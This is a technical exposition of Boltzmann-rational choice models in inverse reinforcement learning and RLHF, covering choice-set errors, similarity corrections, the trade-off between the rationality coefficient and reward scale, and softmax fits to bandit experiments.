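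The formula also fails when a candidate reward has a low point at the demonstration instead of a peak, because the fitted curve then rises without limit on either side, instead of falling like a bell curve, and the area under it is infinite. To avoid this, Levine and Koltun add an artificial feature that creates a peak, then gradually reduce the feature's weight to zero.

#### Sampling the alternatives

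Another approach, importance sampling, is to draw trajectories at random from some distribution q and average exp(β r(ξ))/q(ξ). Dividing by q corrects for drawing some trajectories more often than others. The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on q.

With all three roads open, the commuter's normalising sum under "speed" is 11.11. If q gives the motorway a probability of 1% and splits the rest equally between the other two roads, the estimate is correct on average, but 37% of batches of 100 draws will miss the motorway and give an estimate of about 3.8. If q instead gives each road a probability proportional to its weight, a single draw of any road gives exactly 11.11. But these are the Boltzmann-rational commuter's own choice probabilities, which depend on a reward the learner doesn't yet know.

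Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, learn the sampler and the reward together:

1. Start with a controller that acts randomly or roughly follows the demonstrations.
2. Run the controller and add its trajectories to a pool.
3. Adjust a neural network that computes the reward so that the demonstrations become more probable, using the pool to estimate the normalising sum.
4. Improve the controller a little under the new reward, with a bonus for randomness, and return to step 2.

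*A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) explains that under the true reward, the ideal sampler has the same distribution as the demonstrations. A successful run therefore also produces a controller that imitates the person.

When the batches of samples are small, the network can raise the reward of the demonstrations without limit, because no sampled trajectory resembles them closely enough for the sum to rise too. Finn and colleagues often saw this failure and prevented it by adding the demonstrations to the samples.

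They tested the method on a robot that had to put a plate in a rack and pour almonds into a cup, with 25 to 30 human demonstrations of each task. The controller succeeded every time with the plate and 84.7% of the time with the almonds, compared with 0% and 10% for an earlier method that doesn't adapt its sampler. But a fresh controller trained on the learned pouring reward for new cup positions succeeded only 34% of the time. The reward was accurate mainly near the trajectories the robot had already tried. That may be acceptable for getting almonds into a cup, but it is a serious weakness in a method for finding out what somebody wants.

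#### Sampling the rewards

Bayesian methods that score each action by its Q-value need only a short sum over the actions available in each state. Computing the Q-values takes longer, because each new candidate reward requires solving a planning problem, and a sampler may try thousands of candidates.

ValueWalk, the sampler in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoids the planning by starting from Q-values and calculating rewards from them. The reward for an action is its Q-value minus the expected value of the best action that can follow. On a grid with 9 states, ValueWalk took 0.20 seconds per effectively independent sample, against 0.86 for Ramachandran and Amir's PolicyWalk. With 144 states, ValueWalk took 0.77 seconds and PolicyWalk took 246.

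ValueWalk was still slow on harder problems. It took between 2 and 19 hours on simulated control tasks such as landing a spacecraft, which the rival method AVRIL learned in 1 to 5 minutes. AVRIL uses variational inference, which fits simple distributions, here bell curves, to the posterior. This approximation is faster but less accurate. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues tested AVRIL on 100 random gridworlds, and its 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of states. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that a variational method's uncertainty estimates were too unreliable for deciding which demonstrations to request.

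Bajgar and colleagues trace AVRIL's overconfidence to its use of a single best estimate of the Q-values. Their own variational method, QVIRL, keeps a distribution over them, and its 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states. It also learned to play Pong and Space Invaders from raw pixels, scoring about as well as a leading method that provides no uncertainty estimates. The demonstrators in the gridworlds and the games were simulated agents that followed the Boltzmann formula, so these experiments are good tests of the computation but not of whether people choose this way.

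Other recent methods still sample the alternatives or avoid the sum. *rePIRL* (2026) learns rewards for the reasoning of language models. The sum would run over far too many texts to compute, so it is estimated with samples from the model being trained. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on guided cost learning and criticises earlier versions of that method for needing long demonstrations and many rounds of sampling. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* avoids the sum over trajectories by training a classifier to predict the person's actions and then using regression to recover the rewards.

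### When the assumed set is wrong

Even an exact sum is misleading if it covers the wrong options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop sells an expensive, flashy packet and a cheaper, duller one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

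Freedman and colleagues classify errors in the learner's set of options by two criteria. The first is whether the set omits options the person had, includes options she lacked, or both. The second is whether she could choose the best option across the learner's set and her own.

They tested each kind of error in four gridworlds with a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person picked the best path from her own set, and a learner inferred her reward using a different set. *Regret* is how much less true reward the learner gets by acting on this inference than by acting on one made with the correct set. It is negative when the error helps.

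| Class | Learner's set | Person could choose the best option | Mean regret | Usual effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves options out | Yes | 0.04 | Too high |
| A2 | Adds options | Yes | −0.04 | Too low |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 | Too high |
| B2 | Adds options, including the best | No | 0.23 | Too low |
| B3 | Does both, and adds the best | No | 2.06 | No clear direction |

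The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The high mean in the last row comes from a few disasters, the worst with a regret of 24.7. With only 24 runs per class, that mean is very uncertain (its standard error is about 1.3), and so is the frequency of such disasters.

The first two rows are mirror images because swapping the two sets turns one kind of error into the other and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and each pair of sets is equally likely to occur either way round. This was true of their random draws, but it isn't true when an engineer always assumes that the person could have done anything.

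#### Learning the opposite of the truth

In the worst case, the person has two bad paths and picks the one that crosses slightly less lava. The learner's set contains that path and several shorter paths with less lava, which she couldn't take, but not the path she rejected. Her choice is the longest path in this set and crosses the most lava, so the learner infers that she likes lava and long journeys, when she dislikes both. The same reversal occurs in the last row of the commuter table, where the learner adds the closed motorway and leaves out the riverside road.

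When Freedman and colleagues gave the learner a set that included the rejected path and some better ones, it correctly inferred that she disliked lava but still concluded that she liked long journeys.

They also tried a more realistic error. The simulated person assumed that every path had to finish at the goal, so she never considered one that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. The learner treated that path as one she had considered and rejected. Having that one extra path in the learner's set of options produced a regret of 0.67.

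#### Assuming that people could have done less

Freedman and colleagues tentatively recommend erring towards a large choice set, while Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend a small one. Their example is a person using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee, who spills some because the controls are difficult. If the choice set the robot assumes for her includes keeping the cup upright, the robot learns to spill coffee.

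Their robot compares each demonstration with alternatives that would have been at least as easy to produce. It generates them by adding small random errors to the person's path, by using fewer joystick inputs, or by holding the inputs steadier. These alternatives tend to spill more coffee than the demonstration, which suggests that the person was trying not to spill.

The robot can't rely on her to reveal her limits, because she is trying to give good demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if she can either tilt the cup or flip it over, with β = 5 and rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the robot has at most a 29% chance of seeing a flip in 50 demonstrations.

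Ten students tried three joystick tasks, and the small generated sets led to more accurate rewards and better robot behaviour than assuming that any path was possible. The result is encouraging, but the tasks were designed so that people couldn't demonstrate what they wanted. If someone tilts the cup on purpose, the same method could treat the tilt as an accident.

#### How far the two agree

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that too large a set of options makes a learner overconfident, whereas in Freedman and colleagues' random trials, adding options usually made it underconfident. The proof assumes that people choose perfectly, so an extra option can only rule out more rewards. With a finite β, an extra option lowers the probability of the observed choice under every reward, and confidence depends on how those probabilities compare across rewards.

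In the commuter example, wrongly adding a road to the set of options can weaken or strengthen the evidence. Adding the closed motorway to the correct set eliminated the 2.7:1 evidence for "speed". But if she had taken the motorway when only it and the high street were open, wrongly adding the riverside road would have raised the evidence from 2.7:1 to 7.4:1. Large sets still produced overconfidence in Jonnavittula and Losey's simulations, which used finite values of β, so their finding doesn't depend entirely on perfect choice.

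Their practical advice is easier to reconcile. In Freedman and colleagues' trials, adding other options did no harm on average when the person could have taken the best one. If she couldn't, a learner that assumes a large set will infer that she rejected something she would have preferred, which is the error Jonnavittula and Losey want to avoid. Both results support including the worse options that she could have chosen. In the lava example, these options stopped the learner from concluding that she liked lava, and in the coffee example the robot learns mostly from them.

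### Near-duplicate options

A choice set can also mislead when every option in it was available. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu objected that Luce's axiom mishandles similar options. Economists now usually illustrate the problem with buses. A traveller likes driving and taking the red bus equally, so she does each half the time. The bus company then adds an otherwise identical blue bus. The Boltzmann formula gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so it predicts that she will drive less often, although nothing she cares about has changed.

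The error comes from independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at 1 to 1. As with the identical cups of coffee, independent noise is implausible here, because a traveller who feels like reading on the way to work will find both buses more attractive.

Pitis gives a version for language models. Suppose a model chooses among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The formula gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91% and the distinct answer 9%. Changing β has no effect, because all the rewards are equal. For the distinct answer to reach 50%, its reward would have to be 2.3/β higher. Conversely, if a person treats the paraphrases as one answer and picks the distinct answer half the time, a learner using the formula will wrongly infer that she values it 2.3/β more than the others.

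#### Putting similar options in nests

McFadden's nested logit model, from 1978, groups similar options into nests. Within nest k, the person follows the Boltzmann formula with coefficient βₖ. The nest as a whole has value

V = (1/βₖ) ln Σ exp(βₖ r(c))

where the sum runs over the options in the nest, and the person chooses between nests with probabilities proportional to exp(μV). If μ equals βₖ for every nest, this is the ordinary formula. A smaller μ makes options in the same nest compete mainly with one another.

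If the ten paraphrases form one nest and each have a reward of zero, the nest's weight, exp(μV), is 10^(μ/βₖ). The distinct answer has a weight of 1.

| μ/βₖ | All ten paraphrases | Distinct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 56% | 44% |
| Approaching 0, with μ fixed | 50% | 50% |

Someone has to decide which options the model groups together and how strongly they compete. This is simple for two buses but harder for driving routes, which can overlap for most of their length before separating. Pitis regards nested preferences in RLHF as an open research direction.

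#### Discounting by similarity

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, replace the nests with a continuous measure of similarity. Their model divides each trajectory's weight by its total similarity to all the trajectories in the set, itself included:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(β r(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

The similarity s is highest when two trajectories have the same features, such as length or distance from an obstacle, and falls along a bell curve as their features differ more. Ten identical trajectories that are unlike any others each have their weight divided by ten, so together they count as one.

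The similarity correction also affects the previous section's choice between action A, which led to one path worth 1, and action B, which led to ten paths worth 0.9. Scoring whole trajectories gave A a probability of only 10%. The correction raises this to 52% if the ten paths are effectively the same road, but leaves it at 10% if they are quite different roads.

Bobu and colleagues tested the model with 80 people recruited online and excluded three for inattention. One group chose between equally long routes to the left and right of an obstacle, and 47.5% went left. A second group, of 37 people, saw the same left-hand route and three similar routes on the right.

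| | Share going left |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann prediction | 23% |
| Similarity-corrected prediction | 47.5% |
| Observed | 41% |

The observed share differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the corrected one. But with only 37 people, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, so the experiment is better evidence against the Boltzmann prediction than for this particular correction. The group also favoured one of the three right-hand routes, which neither model predicted.

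A Boltzmann learner also infers too little from a demonstration when many other good trajectories resemble it, because these near-duplicates enlarge the normalising sum, and too much when few do. If the learner estimates the sum from a sample of trajectories, what it infers can therefore depend on which ones it samples.

Bobu and colleagues checked this with twelve people who guided a robot arm carrying a mug. They repeated each inference with ten different random samples of trajectories. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, and the learner used one person's demonstration, the similarity correction gave more consistent results with samples of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, but there was no significant difference with 300 or more. When they pooled all twelve demonstrations, the correction made the results less consistent. They don't know whether it also made the results less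 accurate.

The correction also depends on which features the designer uses to measure similarity. If the features are only the length of each road and the number of turns, the learner may treat the high street and the riverside road as near-duplicates, even if the commuter cares a great deal about the view.

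## What the rationality coefficient measures and how it trades off with reward scale

Once the rewards and the choice set are fixed, the only number left in the formula is β. It appears only as a multiplier of reward, so we can't tell from choices alone how much of the product is β and how much is reward. Researchers usually describe β as a measure of how rational a person is, which makes it sound like a trait that could be tested separately from reward.

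### Only the product counts

For any positive number k,

(β/k) × (k r(c)) = β r(c)

Multiplying every reward by k and dividing β by k therefore leaves every choice probability unchanged. The commuter takes the motorway 67% of the time whether her roads are worth 2, 1 and 0 with β at 1, 4, 2 and 0 with β at 0.5, or 200, 100 and 0 with β at 0.01. We cannot tell these cases apart from her choices, however many evenings we record. The same holds for sequences of actions, because multiplying every reward by k multiplies every Q-value by k. Soft Q-values also scale by k, because the 1/β coefficient on their entropy bonus grows by the same factor.

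Pitis concludes that any claim about the "right" temperature is meaningless until somebody fixes the reward scale. The coefficient's unit is one over the unit of reward. Suppose the commuter's reward is time saved, and each road is ten minutes quicker than the next. Her choices then correspond to β = 0.1 per minute, or 6 per hour, so saying that she "has β = 5" is incomplete without a unit. Her choices do determine β times the reward gap between two roads, which equals the logarithm of the odds of choosing the faster road over the slower one. For the motorway and the high street, this product is 1 whatever the unit of time.

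Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, face the same problem when they infer the payoffs of a two-player game from how people play it. A careful player in a low-stakes game behaves exactly like a careless player in a high-stakes one. Earlier methods assumed the temperature was known, and Virk and colleagues point out that assuming the wrong temperature biases the scale of every inferred payoff.

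β could still be real. In *Note on the scale parameter*, Bierlaire warns students of choice modelling that a parameter can exist even though the data don't identify it, and that they should remember this when they apply a fitted model somewhere new. If β is the inverse of the noise in the commuter's judgement, it might fall on evenings when she is exhausted, even though her preferences haven't changed. A learner that had observed her only when she was rested would then expect her choices on those evenings to be more consistent than they are.

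### The sign, and the wider problem behind it

Changing the sign of both β and the rewards also leaves their product unchanged. Someone who takes the motorway 67% of the time, the high street 24% and the riverside road 9% could want speed and have β = 1, or could equally want scenery and have β = −1, which means she tends to choose against her own wishes. This ambiguity is more dangerous than the one about scale, because a learner that picks the wrong sign will rank her options in reverse. Researchers usually require β to be non-negative, which assumes that people lean towards what they want.

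Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. Boltzmann choice with a particular β is one planner. They prove, much more broadly, that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce what the person did. The result assumes the learner already knows the person's behaviour perfectly, so more observation can't help.

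A preference for simple explanations does not rule out such a contrived planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward, and absurd explanations do very well by this measure. The commuter might want nothing and just behave this way. She might always want to do exactly what she is doing, or always want to avoid it and fail. Each of these explanations takes little more than a description of her behaviour. A realistic account, in which she wants to get home early but misses junctions when she is tired, probably takes a longer program. Reversing the signs of that account's planner and reward also gives an account of about the same length in which she wants the opposite.

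The simplicity argument isn't conclusive, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the realistic account would be the shortest in some contrived languages, and they argue only about reasonable ones, a term nobody has defined precisely. But the first theorem doesn't depend on simplicity. Whatever policy the learner adopts, some reward function that fits the behaviour gives that policy at least half of the worst possible regret. Asking the commuter what she wants doesn't solve the problem either, because her answer is more behaviour, and the learner needs a model of how her answers relate to her wishes.

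Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" that it can't get from observation. Boltzmann choice with a positive β is a strong assumption of this kind. For a single choice from a known list, it narrows the candidates from every possible reward function to one set of rewards, up to an added constant and a positive factor. Armstrong and Mindermann regard the unknown factor as unproblematic, because rescaling a reward function doesn't change the order of a person's preferences.

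### Conventions that fix the scale

Econometricians usually fix the scale of the noise. Bierlaire, for example, sets the scale parameter, his name for β, to 1 and estimates the weights on time, cost and so on in the unit that results. A weight then measures the effect of a minute or a pound relative to the spread of everything the researcher hasn't observed. The unit still depends on the model. SAS's software manual *The BCHOICE Procedure* notes that the noise in a logit model has a variance of about 1.6, so its weights come out about 1.3 times as large as they would with a variance of 1. Preference learning often follows the same convention implicitly because, as Kaufmann and colleagues observe, the usual Bradley-Terry model has a rationality coefficient of 1.

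In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers more often restrict the reward. Virk and colleagues require the vector of reward weights to have length 1. Their method estimates the ratio of the weights to the temperature by least squares, then rescales it to meet this requirement, which also gives the temperature. This works only if the players don't choose uniformly at random and the game has enough variety to separate the features. If the true length is 5, the estimated temperature is a fifth of the true one, but the relative sizes of the weights are still right. In simulations, the error in the weights' direction stayed low for assumed lengths between a tenth of the true length and ten times the true length.

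Limiting rewards to a range sets only a minimum for β, because a learner can always shrink the rewards and raise β to compensate without leaving the range. The commuter's log odds for the motorway over the riverside road are 2, so if her rewards lie between 0 and 1, β must be at least 2. To determine both the rewards and β, the learner must also assume either that her best road is worth exactly 1 and her worst exactly 0, or that β has a particular value.

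Another option is to make the reward weights add up to one, as *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) does when it learns how much each user cares about several qualities of a language model's answers. Fitted weights of 3 on accuracy and 1 on brevity would become 0.75 and 0.25, with β = 4. This requires nonnegative weights, so it doesn't suit a feature that some people like and others dislike.

Money provides a unit for measuring reward that is defined outside the model. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* studies a planner who allocates tasks and pays people to take them on.

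In this 2025 paper, a person's utility is the payment minus a private cost, and the planner asks her to compare two allocations with different payments. The planner knows the payments, so β is the only unknown multiplying them. If two tasks are equally tiresome and she picks the one that pays £1 more 73% of the time, her β is 1 per pound. If she then picks one task over another 88% of the time at equal pay, the private cost of the task she prefers is about £2 lower.

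Measuring β per pound can mislead, because a pound matters more to some people than to others. If two people judge equally carefully but one cares half as much about money, her β per pound is half as large, so she looks noisier than she is.

The table gives the commuter's coefficient under several conventions, assuming ten minutes are worth £2 to her. Her behaviour is the same in every row.

| Convention | Motorway, high street, riverside | β |
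|---|---|---|
| Noise fixed | 2, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Best road worth 1, worst worth 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 2 |
| Average 0, root-mean-square 1 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 | 0.82 |
| Minutes saved | 20, 10, 0 | 0.1 per minute |
| Pounds | 4, 2, 0 | 0.5 per pound |

### Comparing two data sets

The choice modellers Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere pointed out that fixing the noise at 1 expresses each data set's weights in units of its own noise. Weights from two data sets therefore cannot be compared directly unless the noise is equally large in both.

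Suppose a survey in one city gives a weight of −0.10 per minute of travel and −0.50 per pound, and a survey in another gives −0.05 and −0.25. People in both cities would pay 20p to save a minute, because the scale cancels when one weight is divided by the other. The weights in the second city may be half as large because people there care half as much about both time and money, or because a confusing questionnaire made their answers noisier. If the second survey's weights had been −0.05 and −0.50, people there would pay only 10p to save a minute, and a difference in noise alone could not explain that.

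In Swait and Louviere's test, the researcher fits both data sets with one shared set of weights and a free ratio between the two scales, then checks whether separate weights would fit much better. If they would, the two groups want different things. It makes sense to ask whether one group chose more noisily than the other only if separate weights wouldn't fit much better.

The same question arises about individuals. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes an argument that much of the apparent variation in taste is really variation in scale, with all of a consumer's weights larger or smaller together. It builds a model that allows both kinds of variation and tests it on ten data sets. Such a model can't fully settle the argument. If people's weights can vary in any pattern, they can all rise and fall together, and differences in how much people care could produce that pattern as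 easily as differences in noise.

### When the scale matters

If a learner uses the inferred reward only to rank policies, the reward's scale doesn't matter. Doubling every reward doubles the expected total reward of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. This holds only when the same factor applies to all the rewards, so scale does matter when the learner combines the inferred reward with something that has its own scale.

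#### Pooling people

When several people share a reward function, we can infer their relative rationality coefficients from their choices. If one worker's log odds are twice another's on every pair of items, her β is twice as large, whatever the unit of reward. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this to weight crowdworkers' answers, giving each worker a coefficient between −1 and 1. A value of 0 represents someone who clicks at random, and a negative value represents someone who tends to give the wrong answer on purpose.

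Shejole and colleagues call a worker with β = 1 perfect, which is misleading because that worker still picks the worse of two items 27% of the time when the items' rewards differ by one unit. To fix the scale, they shift the rewards to average zero and rescale them to a root-mean-square of 1, adjusting the workers' coefficients to compensate. Fixing the sign requires a further assumption, such as that most workers are trying to help, because reversing the sign of every reward leaves the average and root-mean-square unchanged.

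They tested the method on about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces looked older, made by 4,091 workers. It put 79.2% of pairs in the right order, compared with 79.0% for a model that treats all workers alike. The data's creators had already removed workers who failed easy test questions, which may explain the small gain. On a smaller set of judgements about the difficulty of reading passages, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%, though a rival model of worker quality reached 70.0%. But when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the face data, up to 44% of all workers, models with a coefficient for each worker did far better than the model that treats all workers alike.

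Faces have true ages, so a higher coefficient on that task means better judgement, but preferences have no such check. Suppose Anna picks the warmer of two thermostat settings 88% of the time, and her housemate Ben picks the cooler one 73% of the time. If they answer equally carefully, Anna's preference is about twice as strong as Ben's, and a fair compromise might lean her way. If Ben's answers are twice as noisy, their preferences are equally strong. Setting β = 1 for both assumes, without evidence, that they answer equally carefully.

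#### Pooling kinds of feedback

*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) combines ratings with pairwise comparisons and gives each an accuracy parameter, which serves as β but for normal rather than logistic noise. Multiplying all the item values by k and dividing both accuracies by k doesn't change any predictions, so the paper fixes the spread of the item values in advance. This rescaling also doesn't change the ratio of the two accuracies, which determines how many comparisons a rating is worth. Ghosal and colleagues estimate a coefficient for each kind of feedback by asking people to pursue a known reward.

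#### Known costs and penalties

A navigation app that learns from a commuter's routes may have to decide whether a toll is worth paying. Her log odds of choosing the motorway over the high street are 1. If the app assumes β = 1 per pound, it estimates that the motorway is worth £1 more to her and pays a toll of 80p. If her β is really 2 per pound, the motorway is worth only 50p more, so the app wastes 30p of her money even though it ranked the two roads correctly before the toll.

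The best language model under a KL penalty depends on the learned reward divided by the KL coefficient λ, so the scale of the reward affects how far training moves the model. Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely, their learned rewards differ by 0.2, and λ is 0.1. The trained model then picks the better answer 88% of the time. If the same preferences had produced rewards twice as large, it would do so 98% of the time. Pitis points out that only the ratio of the reward scale to λ matters, so tuning both is redundant.

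An entropy bonus has the same effect. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) judge a policy by its reward plus such a bonus, and assume that the learner knows the expert's β. If the expert's β is twice the assumed value, the learner recovers rewards twice as large as the true ones, provided they stay within its preset bound. Its policy then has the expert's level of randomness instead of the level that maximizes the objective. More demonstrations don't remove the resulting loss. The paper's upper limit on this loss grows with the square of the relative error in β, so it is 25 times as high for a 50% error as for a 10% error.

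### What a fitted coefficient absorbs

Suppose everyone in a town drives home by the motorway or the high street, and a learner assumes that the motorway's reward is 1 higher for all of them. If 80% of trips are by motorway, the fitted coefficient is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, which appears to describe moderately careless drivers. The fit would also give 1.39 if no driver ever made a mistake, but 80% always took the motorway and 20% always took the high street because they like the shops.

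Other explanations fit the same number. Drivers might choose a road at random on 40% of evenings, or every driver might have an errand on the high street one evening in five.

| Reason for the 80% | A driver takes different roads on two evenings | Motorway's share if its advantage doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise, β = 1.39 | 32% of the time | 94% |
| Random choice on 40% of evenings | 32% of the time | 80% |
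| An errand one evening in five | 32% of the time | 80% |
| Lasting disagreement | Never | 80% |

The last column applies if the errands and the shops still outweigh the time saved. A learner with a single fitted β can't distinguish the rows, even though they call for different actions. Sending everybody by motorway helps drivers who choose at random, but it is a mistake on a fifth of evenings if they have errands, or for a fifth of the drivers if they disagree. Watching the same people repeatedly would reveal the disagreement, and observing choices with larger and smaller gaps between the options would separate Boltzmann noise from the other explanations.

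The chance of a slip of the finger doesn't depend on how much the options differ in reward. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an alternative model in which a labeller follows the Boltzmann formula 90% of the time and otherwise answers at random. If she were perfect whenever she paid attention, she would have a 5% chance of error on every question. Fitting β to her answers would give about 29 for pairs whose rewards differ by 0.1, 2.9 for a difference of 1, and 1 for a difference of 3. A crowdworker who always clicks the left-hand option is perfectly predictable, but if the better item is on the left half the time, the fitted β is about zero.

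Train (2003), in *Logit*, treats the noise in a random utility model as the part of a person's utility that the researcher doesn't know. The errand counts as noise only because nobody recorded it. Once the learner adds errands to its features, the fitted β rises, although the drivers haven't become any more rational. If the noise is fixed at 1, the weight on time rises instead, which can look as if people have started to care more about getting home.

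Some comparisons are harder than others, even when the gap in value is the same. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) studies models in which a choice depends on the value gap divided by the difficulty of comparing the two options, which amounts to a separate β for each pair. It shows that choices pooled across people with different tastes can sometimes reveal the hardest pair. Suppose 95% of customers choose phone contract B over C and 95% choose C over A, but only half choose B over A. If each customer followed their own consistent ranking without error, at least 90% would choose B over A, and a Boltzmann model with a single β predicts 99.7%. Disagreement can't explain the even split, so A and B must be hard to compare. Most data lack such a stark pattern, so difficulty and disagreement can look the same.

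### Letting the coefficient vary

If one number absorbs too much, a natural response is to replace it with several. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* makes β a function of the state, on the grounds that people are less competent in unfamiliar or confusing situations. Written with rewards, its probability for a trajectory is proportional to

exp(Σ β(s) r(s))

where the sum runs over the states the person passes through. The scale problem now appears in every state separately. Doubling β at a busy junction has the same effect as doubling the reward there, so a learner can't tell a driver who is careful at the junction from one who cares a lot about it.

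In the paper, both the reward and the coefficient are weighted sums of the same features of a state, so for one person the two sets of weights can be swapped without changing any prediction. The proposed solution is to observe several people who share a reward but have different coefficients. This helps only because both quantities are weighted sums. If β could be any function of the state, the learner could multiply the reward at the junction by ten, divide everybody's coefficient there by ten, and fit the data just as well. The only evidence for the method so far is that it recovered the parameters of simulated agents in a small grid. The planned tests on people, including recordings of 88 people playing the cooking game *Overcooked*, didn't go ahead.

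A state-dependent β is more useful when the same reward is at stake in several places. If a wrong turn at either of two junctions delays the commuter by ten minutes, and she turns correctly 95% of the time at one and 60% at the other, her coefficient is about seven times as large at the first. This assumes that ten minutes matter equally to her at both.

In RLHF, Horter and colleagues set β for each comparison according to how reliable they expect the feedback to be. They describe this as reweighting the data, so that the reward model learns less from answers that a bias has probably distorted. The quality of the learned reward therefore depends on how accurate those expectations are.

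Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, instead learn the coefficient as a function of the labeller's context, jointly with one reward function for everyone. To separate the two, they require part of the coefficient to be known in advance. For example, the coefficient could be 1 plus an unknown number times the labeller's years of experience, so that a labeller with no experience has a coefficient of 1 and others are measured relative to that. They allow the coefficient to be negative, and interpret zero or negative values as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour.

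The examples of context include gender and age. If most of the town's shop-loving drivers were pensioners, a model of this kind could fit the data by giving pensioners a negative coefficient. It would then treat pensioners' choice of the high street as evidence that the motorway is better.

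## Softmax choice rules fitted to human and animal learning

Psychologists and neuroscientists usually avoid the scale problem by setting the rewards. They pay people in points or coins, treat the points as the reward, and express β per point. They can then infer β from people's choices, whereas a preference learner typically assumes β and infers the rewards. Their experiments test whether choices follow the formula and whether a person's β stays the same from one day or task to the next.

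### The slot machine experiment

In the standard experiment, the multi-armed bandit, a person chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payoffs and sees only the result from the machine they chose. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses an example with 1,000 trials and two machines, one of which gives a point 80% of the time and the other 20%.

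The standard model has a learning rule and a choice rule. The person keeps a running estimate Q(c) of what each machine pays, and when machine c pays r, she updates it:

Q(c) ← Q(c) + α(r − Q(c))

The difference r − Q(c) is the *prediction error*. The *learning rate* α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the latest payoff. If α = 1, she remembers only the machine's last payoff. She then chooses using the Boltzmann formula, or softmax, with these estimates in place of the rewards.

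Here are three trials with α = 0.5, β = 2 and both estimates starting at zero.

| Trial | Estimates (left, right) | Probability of left | Choice | Payoff | Prediction error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 50% | Left | 1 | 1 | Left: 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0 | 73% | Left | 0 | −0.5 | Left: 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25, 0 | 62% | Right | 1 | 1 | Right: 0.5 |

On the third trial she picks the machine with the lower estimate, which the model can only explain as noise.

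### Fitting the model

To fit the model, a researcher multiplies the probabilities of the choices the person made, here 0.50 × 0.73 × 0.38 = 0.14, and looks for the α and β that make this product largest. In practice the computer adds the logarithms of the probabilities, because a product of hundreds of them can round to zero. With one or two parameters, it can try every value on a grid. *Altered Risk-Based Decision Making following Adolescent Alcohol Use* (2012) used a grid to fit choice rules to individual rats, scoring 5,000 temperatures between 0.002 and 10 for each animal. Larger models need a search algorithm, which can stop at a peak that isn't the highest, so Wilson and Collins advise starting it from many points.

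The three choices above fit best with α = 1 and an infinite β, which raises the product to 0.25. With these values, she would never choose the option she values less, and she would remember only the last payoff. Short experiments often produce such extreme estimates. A hierarchical model reduces the problem by estimating the distribution of α and β across all the participants and using it as a prior for each person. *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* (2022) studied a task in which the better option changes without warning, and found that estimates with a fitted group prior were far more reliable than maximum-likelihood estimates.

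Researchers also compare models with different rules. A model with more parameters nearly always fits the same data better, so a common score, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), adds a penalty:

BIC = −2 × log likelihood + k ln T

where k is the number of parameters and T the number of choices. The lowest score wins.

#### Checking that the fit can find β

In a *parameter recovery* test, the researcher simulates choices with known parameters, fits the model to those choices and checks whether the estimates match the known values. Wilson and Collins did this 1,000 times for their two machines. They recovered β best when it was between 1 and 10, and outside that range their estimates of α also got worse. Large values of β are hard to recover because they produce nearly the same behaviour. Once someone has learned that the machines pay 0.8 and 0.2 on average, she picks the worse one about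 2.5 times in 1,000 trials at β = 10 and almost never at β = 20.

Recovery tests a model under ideal conditions, because the simulated person follows the fitted model exactly. Wilson and Collins also recommend simulating the fitted model and comparing its behaviour with the real data. They cite an example by Palminteri and colleagues, in which a simulated learner chooses between machines that sometimes swap payoffs. A model that repeats past choices and ignores reward fits this learner's choices better than a model that stays after a win and switches after a loss. But when simulated, the repeating model never adapts to a swap.

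#### The learning rate and β trade off

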